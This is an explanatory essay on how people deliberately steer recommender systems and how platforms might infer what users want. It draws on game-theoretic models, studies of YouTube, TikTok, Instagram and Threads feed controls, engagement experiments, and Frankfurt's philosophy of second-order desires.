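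The restrictions don't help because they never apply to a choice that Alice faces. Picking *a* from the three blogs reveals that she prefers it to *b* and *c*, and picking *b* reveals that she prefers it to *a* and *c*, so neither choice reveals only part of what the other does. To observe her ranking directly, the company would also need to see her choose between two blogs when picking either would reveal the same thing, and it never does.

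Users who steer a feed may not mind revealing their tastes, but they also care about what the learner infers. Dropping the assumption that people prefer to reveal less only adds possible explanations for their behavior. The theorem concerns what a learner can rule out with certainty, so a learner with outside evidence about how often people hide their tastes can still make good guesses.

To make choices testable again, Cummings and colleagues propose a more specific model:

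> value of choosing *x* = enjoyment of *x* − sum of the costs of being seen to prefer *x* to each rejected option

Suppose Alice picks *b* when the menu is *a* and *b*, but switches to *a* when the company adds blog *d*. Her enjoyment of *a* and *b* hasn't changed, so being seen to prefer *b* to *d* must be worse for her than being seen to prefer *a* to *d*. The table shows two more switches.

| Menu | Her choice | Her choice when *d* is added | Which preference costs more to reveal |
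|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | *b* | *a* | *b* over *d* costs more than *a* over *d* |
| *b*, *c* | *c* | *b* | *c* over *d* costs more than *b* over *d* |
| *a*, *c* | *a* | *c* | *a* over *d* costs more than *c* over *d* |

No set of costs can satisfy all three rows, so these six choices refute the model. A complete test quickly becomes impractical as the number of options grows, so Cummings and colleagues suggest looking for circles like this one instead.

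Even if Alice's choices can refute a model of her behavior, they may not be enough to infer what she likes. If she only ever chooses between two blogs, raising both her enjoyment of blog *a* and her dislike of being seen to choose it by 5 leaves all her choices unchanged. Observing her choices from menus of different sizes helps, because that dislike grows with the number of blogs she rejects and her enjoyment doesn't.

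### Working backward from the strategy

A learner that knows people's strategy can try to work backward from what they do to what they want. Suppose a music service gives a band's keenest fans the best concert seats and judges keenness by how long people play the band's songs. Fans who know this will play the songs more than they otherwise would. If keener fans find the extra listening less tedious, they will still listen the longest, and the service can infer how keen each fan is from their hours.

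*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gives a general condition under which a learner can still tell types of people apart when they try to steer it. If the people to whom the learner wants to give more also find it easier to send a strong signal, there is an equilibrium in which each type acts differently, so the learner loses no information to steering.

But fans respond to what they believe the rule is, and they may be wrong. A fan who has never heard that listening affects the seats will not listen more than usual, so a service that assumes everyone knows will underestimate how keen this fan is. In the music-player experiment, how often people pressed "like" and "dislike" depended on what they had read. A learner would therefore need to know what a person believed before it could infer their enthusiasm from how often they pressed the buttons.

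People may also think about what the learner knows about them. Alice might worry that a company aware of her concern for privacy will treat her avoidance of a blog as a sign that she has something to hide. Cummings and colleagues extend their theorem to any number of levels of this reasoning, such as Alice thinking about what the company thinks she thinks, and find that any set of choices is still consistent with any ranking of the options. A learner that assumes too much strategy can also do worse than one that assumes none, as did the robot that assumed people were teaching it when they were just walking.

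Working backward from behavior to preferences fails when people with different preferences act the same way, like the restaurant raters who all gave a 10 despite their different opinions. The same problem arises when people differ in more than one respect. Two fans may both play the band for 20 hours a week, but one listens out of devotion while the other leaves the songs on mute overnight.

### Giving less weight to data that people can manipulate

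When people differ in how readily they game a rule, Frankel and Kartik show that a learner should commit to relying on their actions less than the data seem to justify. Suppose fans differ in keenness and in gaming ability, meaning how readily they inflate their listening. The two are independent, and each has a variance of 1 and is measured from its average. If β is the weight the service gives to listening, then

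> listening = keenness + β × gaming ability
>
> estimated keenness = β × listening

β appears in the first line because fans inflate their listening more when it counts for more. Substituting the first line into the second gives an estimate that differs from true keenness by (β − 1) × keenness + β² × gaming ability. Since the two traits are independent, the expected squared error is

> (1 − β)² + β⁴

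Suppose the service starts with records from before listening affected the seats, when listening matched keenness exactly. It will treat listening as an exact measure of keenness and set β to 1. Once fans adjust their listening in response, the error is 1, which is no better than ignoring listening and treating every fan as average.

The service can then refit its rule to the new data. After fans have responded to a weight of β, the weight that fits their behavior best is 1 ÷ (1 + β²), so the first refit gives 0.5. Fans then inflate their listening less, so the next refit gives 0.8, and the two after that give 0.61 and 0.73. The weight settles at about 0.68, where neither the service nor the fans have a reason to change.

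The table splits each rule's error into the part caused by gaming, which makes listening a less accurate sign of keenness, and the part caused by using a weight that doesn't fit the data.

| Rule | Weight | Error from gaming | Error from a poor fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore listening | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Take listening at face value | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Refit until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
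| Commit to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

A weight of 0.68 fits the data perfectly, so lowering it slightly hardly worsens the fit. But even a small reduction lessens gaming, which makes listening more informative. The service gains by lowering the weight to 0.59, below which the loss of fit would outweigh the improvement in the data.

The committed weight, β = 0.59, looks too low afterward because fans inflate their listening so little that the data would justify 0.74. If the service switched to 0.74 before fans noticed, its error would fall from 0.29 to 0.26. Once they noticed, the error would rise to 0.37, and further refitting would bring it back to 0.32. Fans also have to believe the service will use the lower weight, because if they kept acting as if it were 0.68, using 0.59 would give an error of 0.33.

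Competition can make such a commitment impossible to keep. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that deliberately underused credit data would be at a disadvantage to banks that used it fully. A service that earns money from listening also has a reason to keep the weight high and encourage the extra hours. If gaming ability is itself worth rewarding, perhaps because it shows determination, the service may do better to commit to a weight above, rather than below, the level where refitting would settle for that goal. With these variances, the higher weight is better when gaming ability makes up more than about 38 percent of what the service wants to match.

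The gain from commitment is small in this example, but it can be much larger when the least keen fans are the best at gaming. Frankel and Kartik describe an extreme case in which refitting does almost as badly as ignoring the data, while commitment removes nearly all the error.

A learner with several signals should most reduce the weight it gives to the ones that are easiest to manipulate. Automatic incognito mode gives some actions no weight at all. Frankel and Kartik cite a study by Bonatti and Cisternas in which sellers learned more from a score that gave less weight to consumers' recent behavior, because consumers then had less reason to distort that behavior.

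The model assumes that everyone wants a higher estimate, just as every shopper wants to look unwilling to pay. It fits recommenders less well because their users want different things. If a recommender is κ-trustworthy for its users, they can do no better than behave naively, so it has no reason to discount their clicks.

### Buttons for rejecting recommendations

A platform can give people a separate way to say what they want, instead of interpreting their clicks more cleverly. YouTube has offered several, including "Dislike", "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel". Ricks and McCrosky (2022) studied these controls for Mozilla in *Does This Button Work?*, using data from 22,722 volunteers.

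The volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's recommendations. When a volunteer clicked it, the extension pressed one of YouTube's own buttons in the background, and which one depended on the volunteer's randomly assigned group. Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds* reports that "Dislike" prevented only 12 percent of unwanted recommendations and "Not interested" 11 percent.

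Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 users of the extension between December 2021 and April 2022. According to *‘Nothing changed’*, 39.3 percent of those who had used YouTube's controls felt the controls made no difference, 27.6 percent saw a change and 23.0 percent had mixed results. Some of the last group said that unwanted videos disappeared but later returned. Many respondents also changed how they watched videos to influence their recommendations. One avoided a video they wanted to watch because they feared politically extreme recommendations, and another logged out to watch Super Bowl commercials. The respondents had chosen to install a tool for studying YouTube's recommendations, so they were probably less satisfied than most users.

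A test using data from August 2022 found a much larger effect. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, created automated accounts that each watched 40 videos on a topic, such as right-wing politics, and then repeatedly used one method to stop YouTube from recommending that topic. "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88 percent of the topic's recommendations from the homepage. None of the methods had much effect on the recommendations YouTube shows beside a video.

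Mozilla's volunteers could reject videos on any topic and then watch similar ones, while Liu and colleagues' accounts did nothing but reject videos from a fixed list of channels. The 88 percent shows what the button could do for a very persistent user, and Mozilla's figure is probably closer to what ordinary users achieved. Many people never used the button. In Liu and colleagues' survey of 300 American adults who used YouTube, 44 percent didn't know it existed.

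In a more recent study of TikTok, *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained an automated account to receive cooking videos, then copied its history to other accounts so that they all started with the same feed. Cooking made up 30.5 percent of the next videos for accounts that kept watching it, 16 percent for those that skipped it, and 4.75 percent for those that marked it "Not Interested". The last figure did not differ significantly from that of an account with no history.

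Kaplan and colleagues then ran 15 longer tests with videos about cooking, fitness and sports betting. In ten of them, "Not Interested" reduced videos on the topic significantly more than skipping did. In these tests, the accounts watched each video on the topic before rejecting it, so TikTok's algorithm evidently gave the button more weight than the viewing.

When the accounts started watching the videos again, the topic returned in 11 of the 15 tests where they had earlier skipped the videos and in 5 of the 15 where they had used "Not Interested". Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse. But a user who goes back to watching cooking videos may have changed their mind, and the algorithm can't distinguish that from a lapse in self-control.

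Automated accounts pursue a single interest more consistently than people do, and platforms keep changing. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that results from tests using such accounts were hard to reproduce and soon went out of date.

### Requests in plain language

Platforms have recently begun to let people describe what they want in words. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced Your Algorithm, a control for its short videos that the company extended to the main feed in June 2026. The control shows users an AI-generated summary of the topics that shape their recommendations and lets them type in topics they want to see more or less often. However, Bell (2026) reports in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that users can't ask it for more posts from accounts they follow.

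Threads, another social network owned by Meta, introduced a similar feature in February 2026. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) explains that users write a public post beginning with "Dear Algo" and say what they want to see more or less of. The request changes their feed for three days, and other people can repost it to apply it to their own feeds. According to Сизов's *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж* (2026), Threads added a private version in June that lasts one, three or seven days.

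Neither company said in its announcement how much a typed request changes the feed. Kaplan and colleagues didn't measure this either, since they tested only skipping and the "Not Interested" button.

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) identifies an "articulation gap", in which people describing the feed they want leave out preferences that matter to them. Its prototype uses a language model to interview users about details and borderline cases they haven't considered. Of the participants, 48 percent preferred the feed based on the interview, 29 percent preferred the alternative and 23 percent were neutral. The interview helped most when people's first descriptions had left out their more unusual preferences.

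People may also want different controls at different times. *PILOT* (2025) describes two studies of a system for customizing feeds on the social network Bluesky. Participants found quick reactions useful while browsing, and rules and plain language useful when deliberately specifying what they wanted. They also needed to see what the system had recorded and check whether it had worked, which few users of ordinary feeds can do.

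### Can people steer with statements too?

A typed request is by definition an attempt to influence the learner, so the learner doesn't have to guess whether the user is steering. Typing a request also lets people steer without giving up anything they enjoy. In the cat video example, a user who could watch the video and type "keep my feed mixed" would get 4.5, compared with 3.5 for skipping the video.

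*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) argues that typed instructions also reflect people's conscious goals better than clicks do, because people often click on "addictive" content out of habit. It proposes giving each user a list of their past instructions, with controls to strengthen or weaken them. Such controls would remove one reason to exaggerate. If a platform responds too weakly to "fewer cat videos", users may ask for none at all, much as restaurant raters give a 1 to pull a higher average down toward 7.

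When the learner and the user have conflicting aims, a statement is easier to fake than an action. A shopper who refuses a good price has to wait for a better one, but one who types "I can't pay more than £5" loses nothing by lying. Partners who share a heating assistant could exaggerate their preferences in words without sitting in an overheated house. In the concert example, if a signal were twice as easy to inflate, the best weight for the learner to commit to would fall from 0.59 to 0.42, and a fan's unsupported claim of devotion to the band would deserve much less weight.

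People distort their answers more when they can see how the answers will affect them, as Bó and colleagues found with questions about risk and film ratings. Stating directly what one would pay has the most obvious effect on the price.

Others may prefer not to make explicit requests. Alice might read her favorite blog in private but not want to name it in a request, especially if the request had to be a public post, as Threads first required.

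People who type requests also still have to manage their clicks as long as the platform learns from both. TechYes' *Meta threads dear algo algorithm* notes that Threads users who want a change to last beyond three days have to interact with the new posts. Someone who asks for less celebrity gossip but reads every item that still appears sends the platform conflicting signals, and it has to choose which to follow.

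## When steering expresses what a person wants and when it misleads

Suppose Maya enjoys celebrity gossip but skips every item so that her feed will show less of it. A recommender that treats skips as signs of dislike will wrongly infer that she dislikes gossip, but she will get the feed she wanted. A recommender that corrects for steering will accurately infer that she enjoys gossip, but if it acts on this, it will start showing her gossip again.

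Maya's skip can therefore be good evidence of what she wants her feed to show, even when it is misleading evidence of what she enjoys.

### A preference about preferences

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between levels of desire. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as read about an actor's divorce. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. As Sider explains in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, people can also want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. Frankfurt's example is an unwilling addict, who craves a drug but doesn't want to act on the craving. If Maya disapproves of her taste for gossip, she acts on the desire she endorses each time she skips it.

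In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) argues that people are more authentic when they act on desires they endorse, and that recommenders work against this by relying on clicks and viewing time. Someone who stops on a video for twelve seconds may consider such videos a waste of time, or may have looked away to talk to their spouse.

Brown's criticism applies mainly to behavior that barely counts as a decision, such as pausing on a flashy video. Maya's skip is a decision, so it may be better evidence of what she endorses than the time she spent reading gossip last week.

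Some steering involves no second-order desire. The user who skipped the cat video wanted variety and had no objection to liking cats. Cen and colleagues distinguish this kind of planning from a conflict between "junk" and "healthy" preferences. Maya might also just be avoiding boredom, in which case she would probably welcome an occasional gossip item. If she disapproves of reading gossip, she may prefer to see none.

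### How engagement can mislead

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach.

In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a planning self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically goes on to the next one. Otherwise the planning self decides whether to stay. The planning self also decides whether to open the app at all. Four quantities determine what happens:

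- *v* is the average value of an item to the planning self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what the user could do elsewhere in the same time.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the planning self is still interested.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which the researchers call "moreishness".

The planning self stays interested for an average of 1/(1 − *q*) items and gains *v* − *W* from each. The impulsive self then keeps the user there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs the planning self *W*. Therefore

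> expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
>
> expected gain = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the expected gain is negative, the user stays away. The table applies the formulas to Maya, with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, assuming that gossip makes a feed more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Planning self's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gossip | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
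| Some gossip | 0.8 | 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| A lot of gossip | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Almost all gossip | 0.8 | 9/10 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |
| No gossip, but articles that interest her for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Two of these feeds produce ten-item sessions, but Maya's planning self gains 10 from one and nothing from the other. A platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps adding gossip, engagement rises until she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the feed with the most engagement always gives the planning self zero gain.

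Maximizing engagement is nearly best for the planning self if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. When the most engaging feed is not the best one, it must either be more moreish than the best one or hold the planning self's interest longer with less valuable items, such as a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

Moreish content can still be worth having. If gossip also raised the average value of an item by 0.8 × *p*, the best feed for Maya's planning self would have a *p* of one-half. Its gain would be 6, compared with 5 for a feed with no gossip, so a recommender that removed all gossip would be removing too much.

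Users in this model can only stay or leave. A deliberate skip identifies an item that the planning self rejects, which session length does not. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms could also ask people how long they want to stay. If Maya wanted to read five items but read ten, the extra five would imply a *p* of 5/6.

### Engagement and stated preference in experiments

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested something close to Maya's choice in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They first asked 898 people how much they "actually" and "ideally" wanted to read various articles, and trained models to predict both answers. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 posts and then received one recommended article, chosen either at random or to match their predicted actual or ideal preference. The main comparison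 covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations differed. Among them, the ideal model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips than a story about a paternity scandal, and the actual model did the reverse.

| Result | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyment, out of 7 | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading, out of 7 | 3.20 | 3.91 |
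| Felt their time was well spent, out of 7 | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again, out of 7 | 3.30 | 3.48 |

All participants read the article, including those who would not have chosen it, so the ratings don't come only from people who were keen to read it. But they rated a single article immediately after reading it, and some may have said that finance tips had made them better off because that seemed the respectable answer. The "actual" preferences also came from what people said they wanted, so the experiment compared two kinds of statement, although one of them predicted clicks better.

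In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) reports that users wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18).

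The researchers then simulated a third feed from the ten tweets each user had said they most wanted. It contained less anger and less hostility between parties than the algorithm's feed, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other party and less hostility toward the user's own party. Hostility toward the other party was about the same in both feeds. Stated preferences can therefore be as partisan as clicks. Nobody used the simulated feed, and it drew on only about 20 tweets per person.

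Some kinds of engagement fit people's values better than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X said they held with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), but posts the algorithm promoted tended to go against them (−0.15). People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, while their replies hardly matched at all, perhaps because people often reply in order to argue. This supports giving more weight to deliberate choices. But only 149 people supplied the data on engagement, and the study did not measure skips.

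*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes software that steers on the user's behalf. It asks users of YouTube Shorts what they want to see more of or avoid, then simulates viewing behavior to train YouTube's recommender accordingly. It also inserts and removes videos itself. In a ten-day study with 15 people, 49 percent of the videos in Compass users' feeds were ones they wanted to see, compared with 20 percent for people who had to start the process themselves and rarely did. The study was small and did not isolate the effect of the simulated viewing. A larger field experiment, described in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), followed 9,386 people for six months, but researchers designed its rankings to produce social benefits they had chosen, rather than to match each user's stated preferences.

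### Reasons to doubt the skip

Maya may be wrong about how the recommender works. If she looks at each gossip item for several seconds before skipping it, a platform that counts viewing time may show her more gossip. Solheim and Wang (2026), in *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media*, report an earlier field experiment in which social media algorithms suggested more weight-loss content to users who showed an interest in body positivity. Someone who sought out body positivity to get away from dieting would have steered the algorithm toward weight-loss content.

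People can also misunderstand what a feed reveals about them. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim woman who sees a lot of conservative religious content. She concludes from it that she behaves like a conservative and distances herself from her relatives, but the platform may be choosing the content because of where she lives. Maya might skip gossip because she thinks her feed proves she is shallow, when the platform is showing the same stories to everyone in her city.

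Maya may also be performing for someone she imagines is watching. If she would happily read gossip in a private mode, she needs privacy more than a different feed. People can feel a similar pressure to give respectable answers when researchers ask them what they want. To reduce that pressure, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) had 20 young adults design a news feed for an invented person instead of for themselves. This may make answers more candid, but it also makes them less informative about what the participants want to read.

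Or Maya may be giving in to pressure, perhaps from a partner who mocks her reading. Outside pressure can produce second-order desires as easily as first-order ones, so she might sincerely want to lose her taste for gossip, but only because someone else has made her ashamed of it.

### Why should the planning self decide?

Even if Maya understands the recommender and nobody is pressuring her, it is not obvious that her disapproval should count for more than her enjoyment. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that they chose to treat the planning self's preferences as the person's actual ones. Their theorems show how engagement can fail to serve those preferences, but they can't show that the planning self deserves priority.

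Frankfurt's theory has the same difficulty. Peeters describes two objections in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. The first is that a desire doesn't gain authority just by being about another desire. The second, from the philosopher Gary Watson, is that the theory leads to an infinite regress. If Maya's desire to read gossip must be backed by a second-order desire, that desire seems to need a third-order one behind it, and so on. Scanlon notes that Frankfurt later put more emphasis on whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with a desire. If Maya skips gossip on Monday and searches for it on Friday, she may not identify wholeheartedly with the desire to avoid it, which is a reason to trust the skip less.

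Watson proposed that what matters is whether people act on what they value. But according to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he later accepted that people can freely do something because it is fun, without thinking it best. Reading gossip could be an example. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) adds that a desire a person disowns may still be central to who they are.

Cowen (1991), in *Self-Constraint versus Self-Liberation*, argues that the impulsive self's well-being counts too, and that a rule-making self that is too strong can harm mental health and stifle spontaneity. The lower enjoyment in Khambatta and colleagues' experiment is therefore a real loss. People can also be unclear about what they want even when they are planning. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, an interview helped people describe the feed they wanted, but written guidance without an interviewer brought no clear improvement.

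These objections are reasons to treat Maya's skip as strong evidence about the feed she wants, but not as proof that the gossip is worthless to her. They don't imply that her impulsive self should decide instead.

### Teaching, misrepresentation and costs to others

Someone who doesn't need coffee one morning but shows a robot where it is anyway is teaching the robot something true, while a shopper who leaves a basket overnight to look hesitant is trying to make the shop believe something false. Maya's skip could do either, depending on how the company uses it. If the company uses the skip only to choose her feed, she is teaching the recommender what to show her, but if it also uses the skip to estimate how many people enjoy gossip, the estimate misrepresents her.

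Steering also differs in whom it can harm. If Maya's skips affect only her own feed, any mistake harms only her. Under collaborative filtering, her skips may also remove gossip from the feeds of strangers with similar histories. Campaigns and decoy clicks can harm strangers too, even when people join them as a protest.

The legitimacy of steering could be judged by the person's intent, the accuracy of the resulting inference, or the effect on others. One version of Maya's case separates these tests. Suppose she wants one item in ten to be gossip, but her feed shows five. The platform responds weakly to skips, so skipping only some of the gossip would reduce it to three. She therefore skips all of it, hoping the platform will infer that she can't stand gossip. The platform settles on one item in ten, but it also cuts gossip for 20 similar readers, five of whom miss it.

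| Test | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Maya tried to create a false belief | Misleading |
| Accuracy | The platform correctly estimated the feed she wants | Legitimate |
| Effect on others | Fifteen readers don't mind the change, but five lose something they like | Mixed |

Intent is the least useful test here. Maya exaggerated only to make up for the platform's weak response, and an honest request for one item in ten would have affected the other readers the same way if the platform had applied it to them. A learner also can't observe intent directly. Intent still matters for judging blame, and someone willing to deceive may do so again when the result is less accurate.

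The best test of whether a learner should follow a signal is how accurate it is about the decision at hand. But accuracy doesn't settle whether the steering is legitimate. People who sincerely dislike a poetry book and campaign to bury it give the recommender accurate information about their tastes, yet they hide the book from its few fans. A buyer who refuses a good price gives the seller an inaccurate estimate of the most they would pay, but few people would say buyers owe sellers the truth about that.

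The best way to distinguish legitimate steering from objectionable steering is by its effect on others, although this requires judging which losses count. A seller who can't charge the most a buyer would pay has a weaker complaint than a reader whose feed gets worse because of a stranger's steering. In Maya's case, the platform could prevent the harm by applying her skips only to her own feed.

### Does correcting people override them?

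If a recommender starts showing Maya gossip again because it infers that she really likes it, she can reasonably object that it has overridden her choice. Brown discusses a related argument by the philosopher Casey Doyle, who holds that predicting a person's mind from data about similar people fails to respect that what they want is up to them. Maya could say that she is entitled to be an exception, even if most people who skip gossip do enjoy it.

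Brown replies that Doyle's argument applies only when someone defers to a prediction without reflecting on it. People can also use predictions to ask questions about themselves, as a BBC journalist did when recommendations for shows with lesbian and bisexual characters led her to realize that she was bisexual. By the same reasoning, a recommender could use data about other people to decide what to ask Maya, and let her answer determine the feed.

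Taking Maya's skips literally can also fail her, because a recommender that infers she dislikes everything about celebrities may stop showing her interviews with film directors. The film viewer who hid a taste for comedy had a similar problem when the platform considered changing its algorithm. Correcting for Maya's steering can therefore serve her if the system infers what she was trying to achieve, but it overrides her if the system treats her enjoyment as all that matters.

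The recommender could keep separate estimates of what Maya enjoys and what she wants to see. It would use her skips to decide how much gossip to show, but not as evidence that she dislikes films. When the two estimates conflict, it could ask, "Do you want less celebrity gossip?" People seem willing to answer such questions. Compass users, who were prompted as they browsed, refined their preferences an average of 11.5 times in ten days, compared with 0.14 times for people who had to start the process themselves, and both groups found their systems about equally easy to use. If Maya says yes and later starts reading gossip again, the recommender can ask again, since her resolve may have weakened or she may have changed her mind.
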